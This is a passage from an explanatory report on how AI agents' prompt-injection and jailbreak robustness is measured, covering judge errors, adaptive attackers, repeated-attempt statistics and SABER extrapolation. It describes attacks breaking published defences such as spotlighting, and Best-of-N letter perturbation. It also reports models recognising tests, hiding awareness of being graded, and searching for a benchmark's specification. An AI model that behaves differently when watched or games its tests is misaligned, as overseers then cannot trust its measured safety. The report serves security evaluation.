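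Yu and colleagues also classify 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) as covering only dangers their designers already knew about. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. A benchmark of known dangers can be a fair sample for an agent whose work rarely changes, such as sorting one company's invoices. But a new tool or a new kind of customer may lead to failures the benchmark never included.

Tests also become outdated. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recall that researchers kept using data sets of network intrusions from the early 1990s for more than a decade, though the data were obsolete within two years. They want security benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as real systems change. But when the basket changes, a rise in the score may come from the model or from the new basket, as the two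 Opus 5 scores illustrate. Statisticians handle this by pricing the old and new baskets in the same month. Evaluators can similarly run one unchanged agent, in one set-up, on both versions of the benchmark.

An old benchmark can also become too easy, because developers may train a model on its tasks or format. The test problems are then more familiar to the agent than those it meets in use. Outsiders can rarely check whether this has happened. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index which found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

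### Small errors in scoring, large errors in the rate

Suppose the test situations match real use perfectly and an agent fails in 0.1% of runs. An AI judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe runs. In 100,000 runs there will be 100 real failures, of which the judge catches 90, and 99,900 safe runs, of which it flags about 500. The tester would report

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.005 \times 99.9\% \approx 0.59\%.$$

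This is almost six times the true rate, even though the judge is right about 99.5% of the time. Roughly 85% of the flagged runs are false alarms.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

A small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate causes a large error in the corrected rate. If the judge flags 0.55% of safe runs but the tester believes it flags 0.5%, the corrected rate will be 0.16% instead of 0.1%. People would have to check about 76,000 safe runs by hand to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence.

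Having people check only the flagged runs takes much less work. They would read about 590 runs and confirm about 90 failures, for a rate of 0.09%. That count would still leave out the ten failures the judge missed, but the error would fall from five times the true rate to a tenth of it.

False alarms also make the relative difference between agents look smaller. With this judge, agents A and B, whose true failure rates are 1% and 0.6%, would score about 1.4% and 1.0%. B would appear to fail 26% less often than A, when it actually fails 40% less often.

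The judge's errors distort a scenario-level rate even more, because it counts a scenario as broken after one success. If those errors are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 200 runs of a scenario in which B never fails, so about 62 of B's 98 safe scenarios would look broken. The tester would report that attackers can get through in about 64 of the 100 scenarios, when the true number is two.

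Independent errors are less serious than systematic ones, and some answers deceive a judge systematically. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by Panfilov and others in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every tested jailbreak monitor that looked only at the model's output. Checking scripts are harder to fool this way because they examine what an agent did rather than what it wrote. Anthropic uses them in its tests of browser agents.

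### One name, several systems

A score describes the system that was tested. With ordinary software, a tester can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and customers can check that their copy has the same hash. Someone who uses an AI model over the internet has only its name to identify it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the provider may change the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or the software that runs it without changing the name.

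They looked for such changes at OpenAI, which attached a code to some responses, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. From March to May 2026 they sent the same request, with the same settings, to six model names and collected 11,600 responses from each. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name. Four of the six names included a date, which researchers usually take to mean a fixed version, but these still had between 37 and 163 codes each. No single code accounted for more than 19% of the responses to any name.

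The result shows that customers cannot use the code to confirm that they have the system a tester examined. It does not show that the models' behaviour kept changing, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and a new code might reflect only a change in hardware. But a model's behaviour has sometimes changed while its name stayed the same. For example, in April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Anyone who had tested the model a week earlier could not know whether the results still applied.

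Two models sometimes answer under one name. Anthropic's filters screen requests to its newest models for dangerous subjects such as hacking, and an older model may answer a flagged request instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this confused outside testers. In one of Anthropic's own programs, they had to search separate logs to learn which model had done the work. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when testers included the older model's answers and 56% when they counted refusals as failures.

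The same arrangement can change a security score. Gray Swan's automated attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In Anthropic's July results, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, in 13 of the scenarios. The later results were the first to include the switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the requests that received an answer. This time 2.68% of attempts succeeded, in 27 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 never handed over a request in this test, and 0.3% of attempts on it succeeded, in seven scenarios, both times. The attacker had evidently not become stronger, so the older model is the likely cause of the rise for Opus 5.

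Fable 5.1's attack success rate in this test was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the answered requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The 9.26% is still the relevant figure for a customer whose requests trigger the filter as often as the test did, because that customer will also mostly get Opus 4.8. A customer who writes software unrelated to security may trigger the filter far less often.

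Configuration errors in the test can also make a failure rate misleading. The Claude models can "think", or write out their reasoning before they act, and some customers can turn this off. In July, attacks on Opus 5's use of a computer screen seemed to succeed about as often without thinking (0.39%) as with it (0.54%). Gray Swan later discovered that the runs "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected results, the rates were 3.57% without thinking and 0.18% with it. A customer who had turned thinking off because of the July figures would have chosen a setting in which attacks succeed about 20 times as often.

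### Agents that suspect a test

Even an unchanged system may behave differently in use if it can tell when somebody is testing it. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 40% of test runs and fails in 0.1% of those, but fails in 1% of the rest. The tester will measure a failure rate of 0.64%. In real use, where the agent has less reason for suspicion, the rate will be closer to 1%. The error could also go the other way, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation might be more reckless than it would be with real money. Two agents with equal failure rates in use could therefore get different test scores only because one recognises tests more often.

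The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that began to recognise BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after processing about 30 million tokens (short pieces of text). The agents then searched the web for the test's specification.

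A tester can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did this less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, but could not explain why. When its researchers examined the model's internal activity, they also found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of being graded without mentioning it. A lower count may therefore mean that a model suspects a test less often, or only that it mentions its suspicion less often, and nobody yet knows how to use the count to correct the measured failure rate.

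### What a certificate covers

An agent may also pass its assessment and change afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit on what any test can establish about this case. If two systems behave identically until an assessor issues a safety certificate, and one then gets worse, any procedure that certifies the sound system 95% of the time must also certify the other 95% of the time. Better statistics or secret random checks during the assessment cannot help, because both systems behave the same way until it ends. The certificate covers only the behaviour the assessor observed, so applying it to later behaviour requires a separate reason to believe that nothing relevant will change.

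Even precise claims about the observed behaviour require many trials. In one of Singh's examples, a simulated task for cooperating robots, the event of interest happens in 45% of trials under normal conditions. The assessor wants a procedure that certifies a system with a 45% rate at least 95% of the time, but certifies one with a 46% rate no more than 0.625% of the time. That takes about 22,942 trials on average, and the assessment had allotted 40. By the same formula, 40 trials could at best separate 45% from about 68%. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the difference, so ruling out a rise of half a point would take about four times as many as ruling out a rise of one point.

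More trials therefore give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaved during the assessment, but the added precision takes a lot of extra testing, and no number of trials can show whether the agent will change later. To detect such a change, someone has to keep scoring the agent while it is in use, and they must be able to withdraw the certificate if they find one.

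## How adaptive attackers change the score

An unchanged agent can fail far more often after a test than during it, because the attacks have changed. Testers must choose their attacks, or a method for producing them, before the test begins, but a criminal can wait until the agent is on sale, try out attacks on a private account and send only the ones that work.

### From the average to the maximum

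Take a single scenario and let $p(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds in it. A static test that gives attack $a$ a share $v_a$ of the runs measures an average, whereas an attacker who knows the best attack gets the maximum:

$$\sum_a v_a\,p(a) \;\le\; \max_a p(a).$$

The gap between the average success rate across attacks and the success rate of the best attack can range from zero to almost 100 percentage points. An average of 1% over 100 attacks could mean that each works 1% of the time, or that one always works and the other 99 never do.

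In the example of the two invented email agents, an attacker who chooses only the scenario succeeds on the first try 1% of the time against agent A and 30% of the time against agent B. Suppose the tester used 100 different wordings of the injected email in every scenario. If all wordings work equally often, choosing the wording doesn't help the attacker, and A is still much safer. But if A's failures in each scenario all come from one wording that always works, while every wording works 30% of the time against B, an attacker who chooses both the scenario and the wording succeeds 100% of the time against A and 30% against B. B is then the safer agent again. The company can tell which case applies if the tester kept the results for each wording.

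An attacker with a private copy of agent A can find the wording that works in at most 100 tries, and the victim sees only the final email. Real attackers seldom find the best attack, because there are too many ways to word an email to try them all. But attackers who rehearse will usually do better than the average, and how close they get to the maximum depends on their skill and how much they spend.

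A developer can lower an agent's average unsafe-action rate without making the most effective attack any less effective. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 attacks that each fool an agent 40% of the time, and another attack that isn't in the benchmark works 90% of the time. The developer trains the agent on the benchmark until each listed attack works only 1% of the time. The score falls from 40% to 1%, but anyone who finds the unlisted attack may still succeed 90% of the time. Such training may sometimes teach the agent something general that weakens the unlisted attack too, but nobody can tell by running the same 100 attacks again.

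### Defences that had passed static tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest ready-made attack in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, then wrote new attacks for this agent. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while writing it.

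In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the type of attack that seemed most likely to work and tuned it. Against most of the 12, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring.

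Two of the defences reword what the model sees. Spotlighting marks off part of the text so that the model can tell which instructions to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but a program that kept revising its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The over 500 participants in an online competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

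Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with these prompt-based defences and the types that worked on models without them. We would expect this if the defences had blocked the listed attacks but not the most effective ones.

Their results do not rank the 12 defences. The group mostly followed the test procedure from each defence's own paper, so a 95% success rate against one is not comparable with 95% against another. The group also put no tight limit on computing power, and says it wanted to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. A 90% success rate therefore shows that strong attacks exist, but not that criminals will find them. The human results are some evidence that they will, since people succeeded in every scenario of a comparison in which the static attack succeeded in none.

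Researchers who study attacks on image-recognition software already knew this. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences in that field. Nasr and colleagues think that testers of language-model defences forgot this lesson, and that their adaptive testing was worse in 2025 than the testing of image software had been a decade earlier.

Some testers have since changed their practice. Anthropic now cites the paper in its system cards (the reports it publishes with each model) and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports results from trained attackers alongside those from a static benchmark.

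Even a test with many attempts can go out of date. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment, with no extra safeguards. In September, a better-trained attacker successfully attacked newer Claude models in almost every coding scenario it tried.

### Fable 5.1 under three attackers

The September results are for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic followed it in November with Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September results are useful because they include a static test and two trained attackers of different strength.

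On Gray Swan's static benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A high success rate on a static benchmark is informative because a criminal could reuse the same attacks unchanged, but a low one is much less informative. Even so, this benchmark provides the only prompt-injection result in the card's executive summary, where Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on it.

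In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains on the same 40 scenarios in which it is then scored. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts, and those successes were spread over 31 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on a more diverse set of attacks. That version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. Neither test included Anthropic's probes, an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions.

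Coding as such does not explain the contrast, since Fable 5.1's static score was even lower for coding (0.3%) than overall.

Most of the successes in both coding tests were against the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which also answered some requests in the static test:

| Attacker | Success rate when the fallback model answered |
|---|---|
| Static benchmark | 0.06% (1 run in 1,653) |
| First version of Shade | 9.77% |
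| Stronger version of Shade | About 89% |

Anthropic reports that every successful attack came through the fallback, which handled about 64% of requests, so dividing its 56.87% figure by 64% gives the last figure, roughly 89%. The static benchmark uses other scenarios, so the first row is only loosely comparable with the rest. But both versions of Shade worked on the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts. The requests that reached Opus 4.8 were not identical in the two tests, but the attacker's training probably explains most of the ninefold rise.

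A trained attacker's success rate is still an average over attempts, but the attacker concentrates those attempts on attacks it has learned to expect will work. As its training improves, the average rises towards the success rate of the most effective attack without exceeding it. The 9.77% rate for Opus 4.8 was therefore not an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. The stronger attacker's results may not be upper limits either for the models it beat less often.

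### How the ranking changes

The table gives the success rates for three Claude models, all with thinking turned on. The rates are shares of all attempts, except in the first row.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark, within 15 attempts | **1.0%** | 4.8% | not reported |
| Coding, first Shade | 9.26% | 2.68% | **0.3%** |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 90.93% | **19.47%** |
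| Coding, stronger Shade, with probes | **12.80%** | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Computer use through the screen, Shade | **0.07%** | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 2.09% | **0.28%** |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate in three rows and Sonnet 5 in the other three. Sonnet 5 has no score on the newer edition of the static benchmark, but it did worse than Opus 5 on the older edition, at 5.9% against 2.0% within 15 attempts. Someone with only the static scores would probably have ranked the models, from best to worst, as Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but the order on the first version of Shade is Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

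The effect of a setting can also depend on the attacker. Turning thinking off seemed to make Sonnet 5 slightly safer against the first Shade (0.15% instead of 0.3%), but it roughly doubled the stronger Shade's success rate, from 19.47% to 40.30%.

Fallback accounts for much of the reversal in coding. The first Shade succeeded more often against models that had more of their requests answered by Opus 4.8. The stronger Shade had no successes in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but it had some in requests that Opus 5 answered itself. In the browsing test, fallback models handled about 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The other eight occurred in the roughly 920 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself, a success rate of about 0.9%.

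Fable 5.1 may be the most robust of the three, with its filters as the only weakness, but the filters also affect which requests reach the model. They react to content about hacking, so the injections that reach Fable 5.1 could be easier to resist than the ones passed to Opus 4.8. Running the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the filters off would settle this, but outside testers cannot do so because Anthropic now requires them to keep its blocking filters on.

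If attackers can influence which model answers, the weaker model's success rate is the one a customer should worry about.

The probes show that a defence can reduce the average attack success rate much more than the number of scenarios an attacker can break. They cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell by more than three quarters, while the number of broken scenarios fell from 38 to 36. The probes are still worth having because an attacker who needs more attempts has to spend more and may be noticed.

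The probes helped Sonnet 5 less, lowering its rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. If they had stopped the same share of successful attacks as they did for Opus 5, Sonnet 5's rate would have been near 4%. The probes may have helped less because attacks good enough to fool Sonnet 5 also tend to get past them.

Some comparisons come out the same in every test. Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Fable 5 on the static benchmark (1.0% versus 6.5%), against both versions of Shade in coding (9.26% versus 9.70%, and 56.87% versus 86.87%), in computer use (0.07% versus 2.50%) and in browsing (2.64% versus 6.04%). A customer upgrading from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't need to know which test is the most realistic, but a customer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 does, because that comparison depends on the test.

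A static benchmark can also make a model look worse relative to other models than adaptive attacks do. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

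### The dispute over permissive threat models

Anthropic calls the threat model in its coding tests deliberately permissive, and highly permissive for the stronger Shade attacker, so it does not treat the results as a forecast of what real attackers will achieve. The attacker trains on the same scenarios it is scored on and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers typically have neither advantage, because they do not know the details of the victim's set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic still considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding test.

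The objection is serious, especially the part about training. An attacker who has practised on a scenario may have learned things that are useful nowhere else, such as how a particular tool lays out its results. An outsider attacking a company with private tools and code would have little to practise on. But many programmers use the same few coding agents on public code, so an attacker can install the same agent, download the same code and rehearse. The 2025 hijacking tests also suggest that some of what attackers learn carries over to new situations. The 81% came from tasks that the red-teamers had not practised on, though these belonged to the same benchmark.

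The complaint about 200 attempts applies to only one of the two figures. Without 200 attempts, Shade might have broken fewer than 38 scenarios. The 56.87%, however, is a rate per attempt, and an attacker who succeeds more than half the time does not need 200 tries. (If Shade learns from its failures within a scenario, its first attempts will do worse than the average. Anthropic does not give a separate rate for first attempts.)

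Detection is an obstacle for someone who keeps attacking the same victim, but less of an obstacle for an attacker who rehearses on a private account, where only the provider could notice. It also does little to stop a criminal who sends one email to a thousand people, because each victim sees only one attempt.

The tests may be too lenient in one respect. Gray Swan trained the first Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1. The browsing test has the same limitation, because its attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7. A real attacker can start practising on a new model the day it goes on sale. The lack of adaptation could partly explain why no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself in the first coding test.

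Nasr and colleagues would reject limiting the attacker's resources. They assume, as security researchers traditionally do, that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power, so that a weak attacker doesn't make the defence look strong. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours is not secure in the way cryptography is. That is a good standard for a researcher who claims to have solved prompt injection, but a company choosing an agent also needs to know how many of the people who might attack it would go to that much trouble.

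For a widely used coding agent that reads public material, results from trained attackers are probably a better guide to risk than the 1.0% from the static benchmark. For an internal agent with unusual tools, the static score could be closer to the real risk, at least until someone with inside knowledge tries to attack it.

### Evidence that could decide it

Gray Swan could fairly easily test the objection about training. It could train Shade on 30 of the 40 scenarios, score it on the other ten, and repeat this with different sets of ten. If the success rate stayed near 57%, Shade's success would not depend on training on the scenarios used to score it, and Anthropic's main reason for discounting the result would no longer hold. If the rate dropped to a few percent, Anthropic would be largely right. Publishing the success rate for the first attempt in each scenario would address the other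 half of the objection.

A live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, comes closer to real conditions because participants decide how much effort to put in. Anthropic used to report results from a bounty in which people attacked its latest model directly, and in July 2026 it was still setting up the one for Opus 5. Participants would adapt their attacks to the current model, which the first Shade did not do. Unlike criminals, though, they would not have to hide, and they would have different things to gain.

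A tester could also compare how well the static and adaptive tests predict competition results. Gray Swan regularly runs new competitions, so the tester could record both scores for each model at release and check later which ranking came closer. Three models would be too few, because they allow only three pairwise comparisons and one lucky guess could decide the outcome. A dozen models would allow 66 comparisons. The competition would also have to include the kinds of work that customers use the agents for, because the computer-use and coding rows of the table rank the same models very differently.

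The most direct evidence would come from agents in use. Anthropic already runs probes in many of its products and could count how often agents followed the injected instructions they encountered. Investigators would also need to find injections the probes missed, perhaps by checking a random sample of sessions by hand, or the count would leave out the most successful attacks. A low rate would suggest that today's attacks are more like those in the static benchmark than like Shade's. But attackers might not have needed anything better yet, and the rate could rise quickly once someone started selling a well-tested attack.

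## How the chance of a breach grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who cannot improve an attack can still repeat it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an email that fails to fool an agent the first time may succeed on the next try. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects an agent only if the attacker gets few attempts.

### The formula for one scenario

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a particular scenario, and assume that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

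$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt has a chance $p$ of 1% of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400. The chance of a breach on each attempt stays the same throughout. For a small number of attempts $k$, the chance of at least one breach is close to $k \times p$ (9.6% for ten attempts). It then rises more and more slowly towards 100%.

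### Why the average gives the wrong curve

This formula works with a benchmark's average attack success rate only if all scenarios are equally hard. Suppose the average over ten scenarios is 10%. If the chance is 10% in each, ten attempts per scenario will cause at least one breach in about 65% of them. If the agent always fails in one scenario and never in the other nine, that share will be 10% no matter how many attempts are made.

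The correct method is to apply the formula to each of the $M$ scenarios and then take the average:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. Beyond the first attempt, the true curve is lower than the one calculated from the average unless all the $p_i$ are equal. The weak scenarios break early, and further attempts in them add nothing, while the scenarios that are still unbroken are mostly the hard ones.

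Attack success rates vary widely between scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a baseline test with 50 attacks in each of 21 agent scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never succeeded.

In Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario and succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in computer use. If all scenarios had been equally hard, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of them at either rate. It did so in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. That one scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes, a success rate of about 7.5% within it. The two averages are almost the same, but the weakness was spread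 over many scenarios in coding and confined to one in computer use, as with agents A and B.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of how often attacks succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table compares them with the rates the formula would predict from the single-attempt rate if all scenarios were equally hard. All five models had thinking turned on.

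| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula for 10 | 100 attempts | Formula for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.4% | 99.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58.0% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |

The formula is fairly close for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts but much too high at 100, where it gives a breach rate of 99.2% instead of the actual 63%. It is also too high for every other model. Single-attempt rates are a poor guide to the differences between models, too. The breach rates of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 differ by one percentage point at one attempt and by 13 points at 100.

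The meaning of the 63.0% depends on what Gray Swan counted as an attempt. The attacks came from a competition Gray Swan held in spring 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 3.4% succeeded, but they were enough to break every model on every target behaviour. Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the attacks for a benchmark, an average of 107 per scenario. Anthropic explains that the Opus 4.5 test used attacks that had worked on several models.

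Each attempt used a ready-made attack from a list, so the 63.0% comes from a static test. Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to do better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls the listed attacks "very strong", so 4.7% is not the chance that an ordinary malicious email succeeds.

The success rate also depends on the kind of attack. Anthropic's system card has one chart for injections hidden in outside material and another that adds attacks typed directly to the model, which a criminal who can only send email cannot use. Adding the direct attacks raised the success rates. Willison reproduces a chart titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", but it is unclear from the title which set of attacks it covers.

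Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because newer Claude models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score. Results on its replacement also fall below the formula's predictions. Single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If all scenarios were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 37.6%, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

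### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A tester could avoid the formula by making as many attempts as an attacker might, but 1,000 attempts in every scenario can be expensive. Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that predicts the result from a smaller test. They studied chatbot jailbreaks, using a list of harmful requests instead of scenarios. In the attacks they studied, called Best-of-N, the attacker generates up to $N$ independent variants of a request and needs only one to work. In the simplest version, a program randomly changes letters and capitals in the request.

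The tester first makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes. The next step is to estimate how the success chances $p_i$ vary between requests. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with density proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

The average chance is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is well below 1, many requests have chances close to zero.

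The tester then finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. This avoids treating each observed frequency as the true chance, a simpler method that can underestimate the risk from requests with no observed successes. A request with a true chance of 0.3% has about a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. A tester who saw 0 successes in 100 attempts and took the true chance to be zero would wrongly predict that the request never succeeds.

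Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the fitted distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken after $N$ attempts. For large $N$ this share follows a power law:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by $10^{-\alpha}$, so the remaining requests break faster when $\alpha$ is large. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but this is what the formula implies.)

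Lastly, the tester anchors the curve at the success rate measured after $n$ attempts, which removes $C$:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 26.4% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 26.4% × $10^{-0.4}$, or 10.5%. Anchoring the prediction to the result at 100 attempts makes it less sensitive to the assumption that the requests' chances of being broken follow a Beta distribution.

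### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two AI judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the simpler method, which treats observed frequencies as true chances.

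For example, when the attacker randomly altered letters in requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts, according to one judge. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%. SABER's largest error was 6.05 percentage points. Its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, so a cautious tester should assume the real risk is slightly higher than SABER predicts.

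The method can work with even less data. In one combination, ten attempts per request were enough to predict a success rate of 93.05% within 50 attempts, and the measured rate was 93.3%. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Feng and colleagues also reversed the calculation to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

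These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation. They do not show that the method would work for a hundredfold one, or for agents, whose scenarios may vary in ways that a list of harmful requests does not.

Ranking attack methods by their success on a single attempt can mislead, because the order can change with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters worked less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes a chatbot comply. By 15 attempts the random method had overtaken ADV-LLM, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. This happens when one method works well on some requests and hardly at all on the rest, while another has a small chance of working on nearly all of them.

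Customers can check for such reversals only if developers publish results for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported how the chance of a breach rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta reported no such results.

### False successes also accumulate

SABER predicts the judge's results, including false alarms. At the 0.5% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, almost every request would appear broken within 1,000 attempts, even if the model refused every time. For attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that used random letter changes, the success rate within 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. The judges may have made different errors or applied different definitions of success, and SABER's accuracy in matching each judge cannot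 show which was right.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, tested how much of a reported success rate comes from chance. They had judges evaluate each jailbreak up to ten times and counted it as a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judges' randomness, so inconsistent judging had caused it. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

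They conclude that published success rates are inflated, and they object to treating a jailbreak that works once in ten attempts like one that works every time. Their stricter rule works well for removing doubtful verdicts, but it can be too strict as a measure of risk. A thief who needs an agent to make only one payment succeeds even if the other nine attempts fail. For repeated attempts, a better approach is to check each apparent success carefully and count a single confirmed success as a breach.

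### Scenarios that may never break

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. But a filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group of requests, a share $\pi$ of the total, with exactly zero chance of breaking. The predicted success rate then levels off at $1-\pi$.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports data that required this change. Many harmful requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. Among the rest, some succeeded almost every time and others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not fit this pattern. Estimating $\pi$ is difficult because, after 100 failures, a request with no chance of success looks the same as most requests with a 0.1% chance. About 63% of requests with a 0.1% chance would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts.

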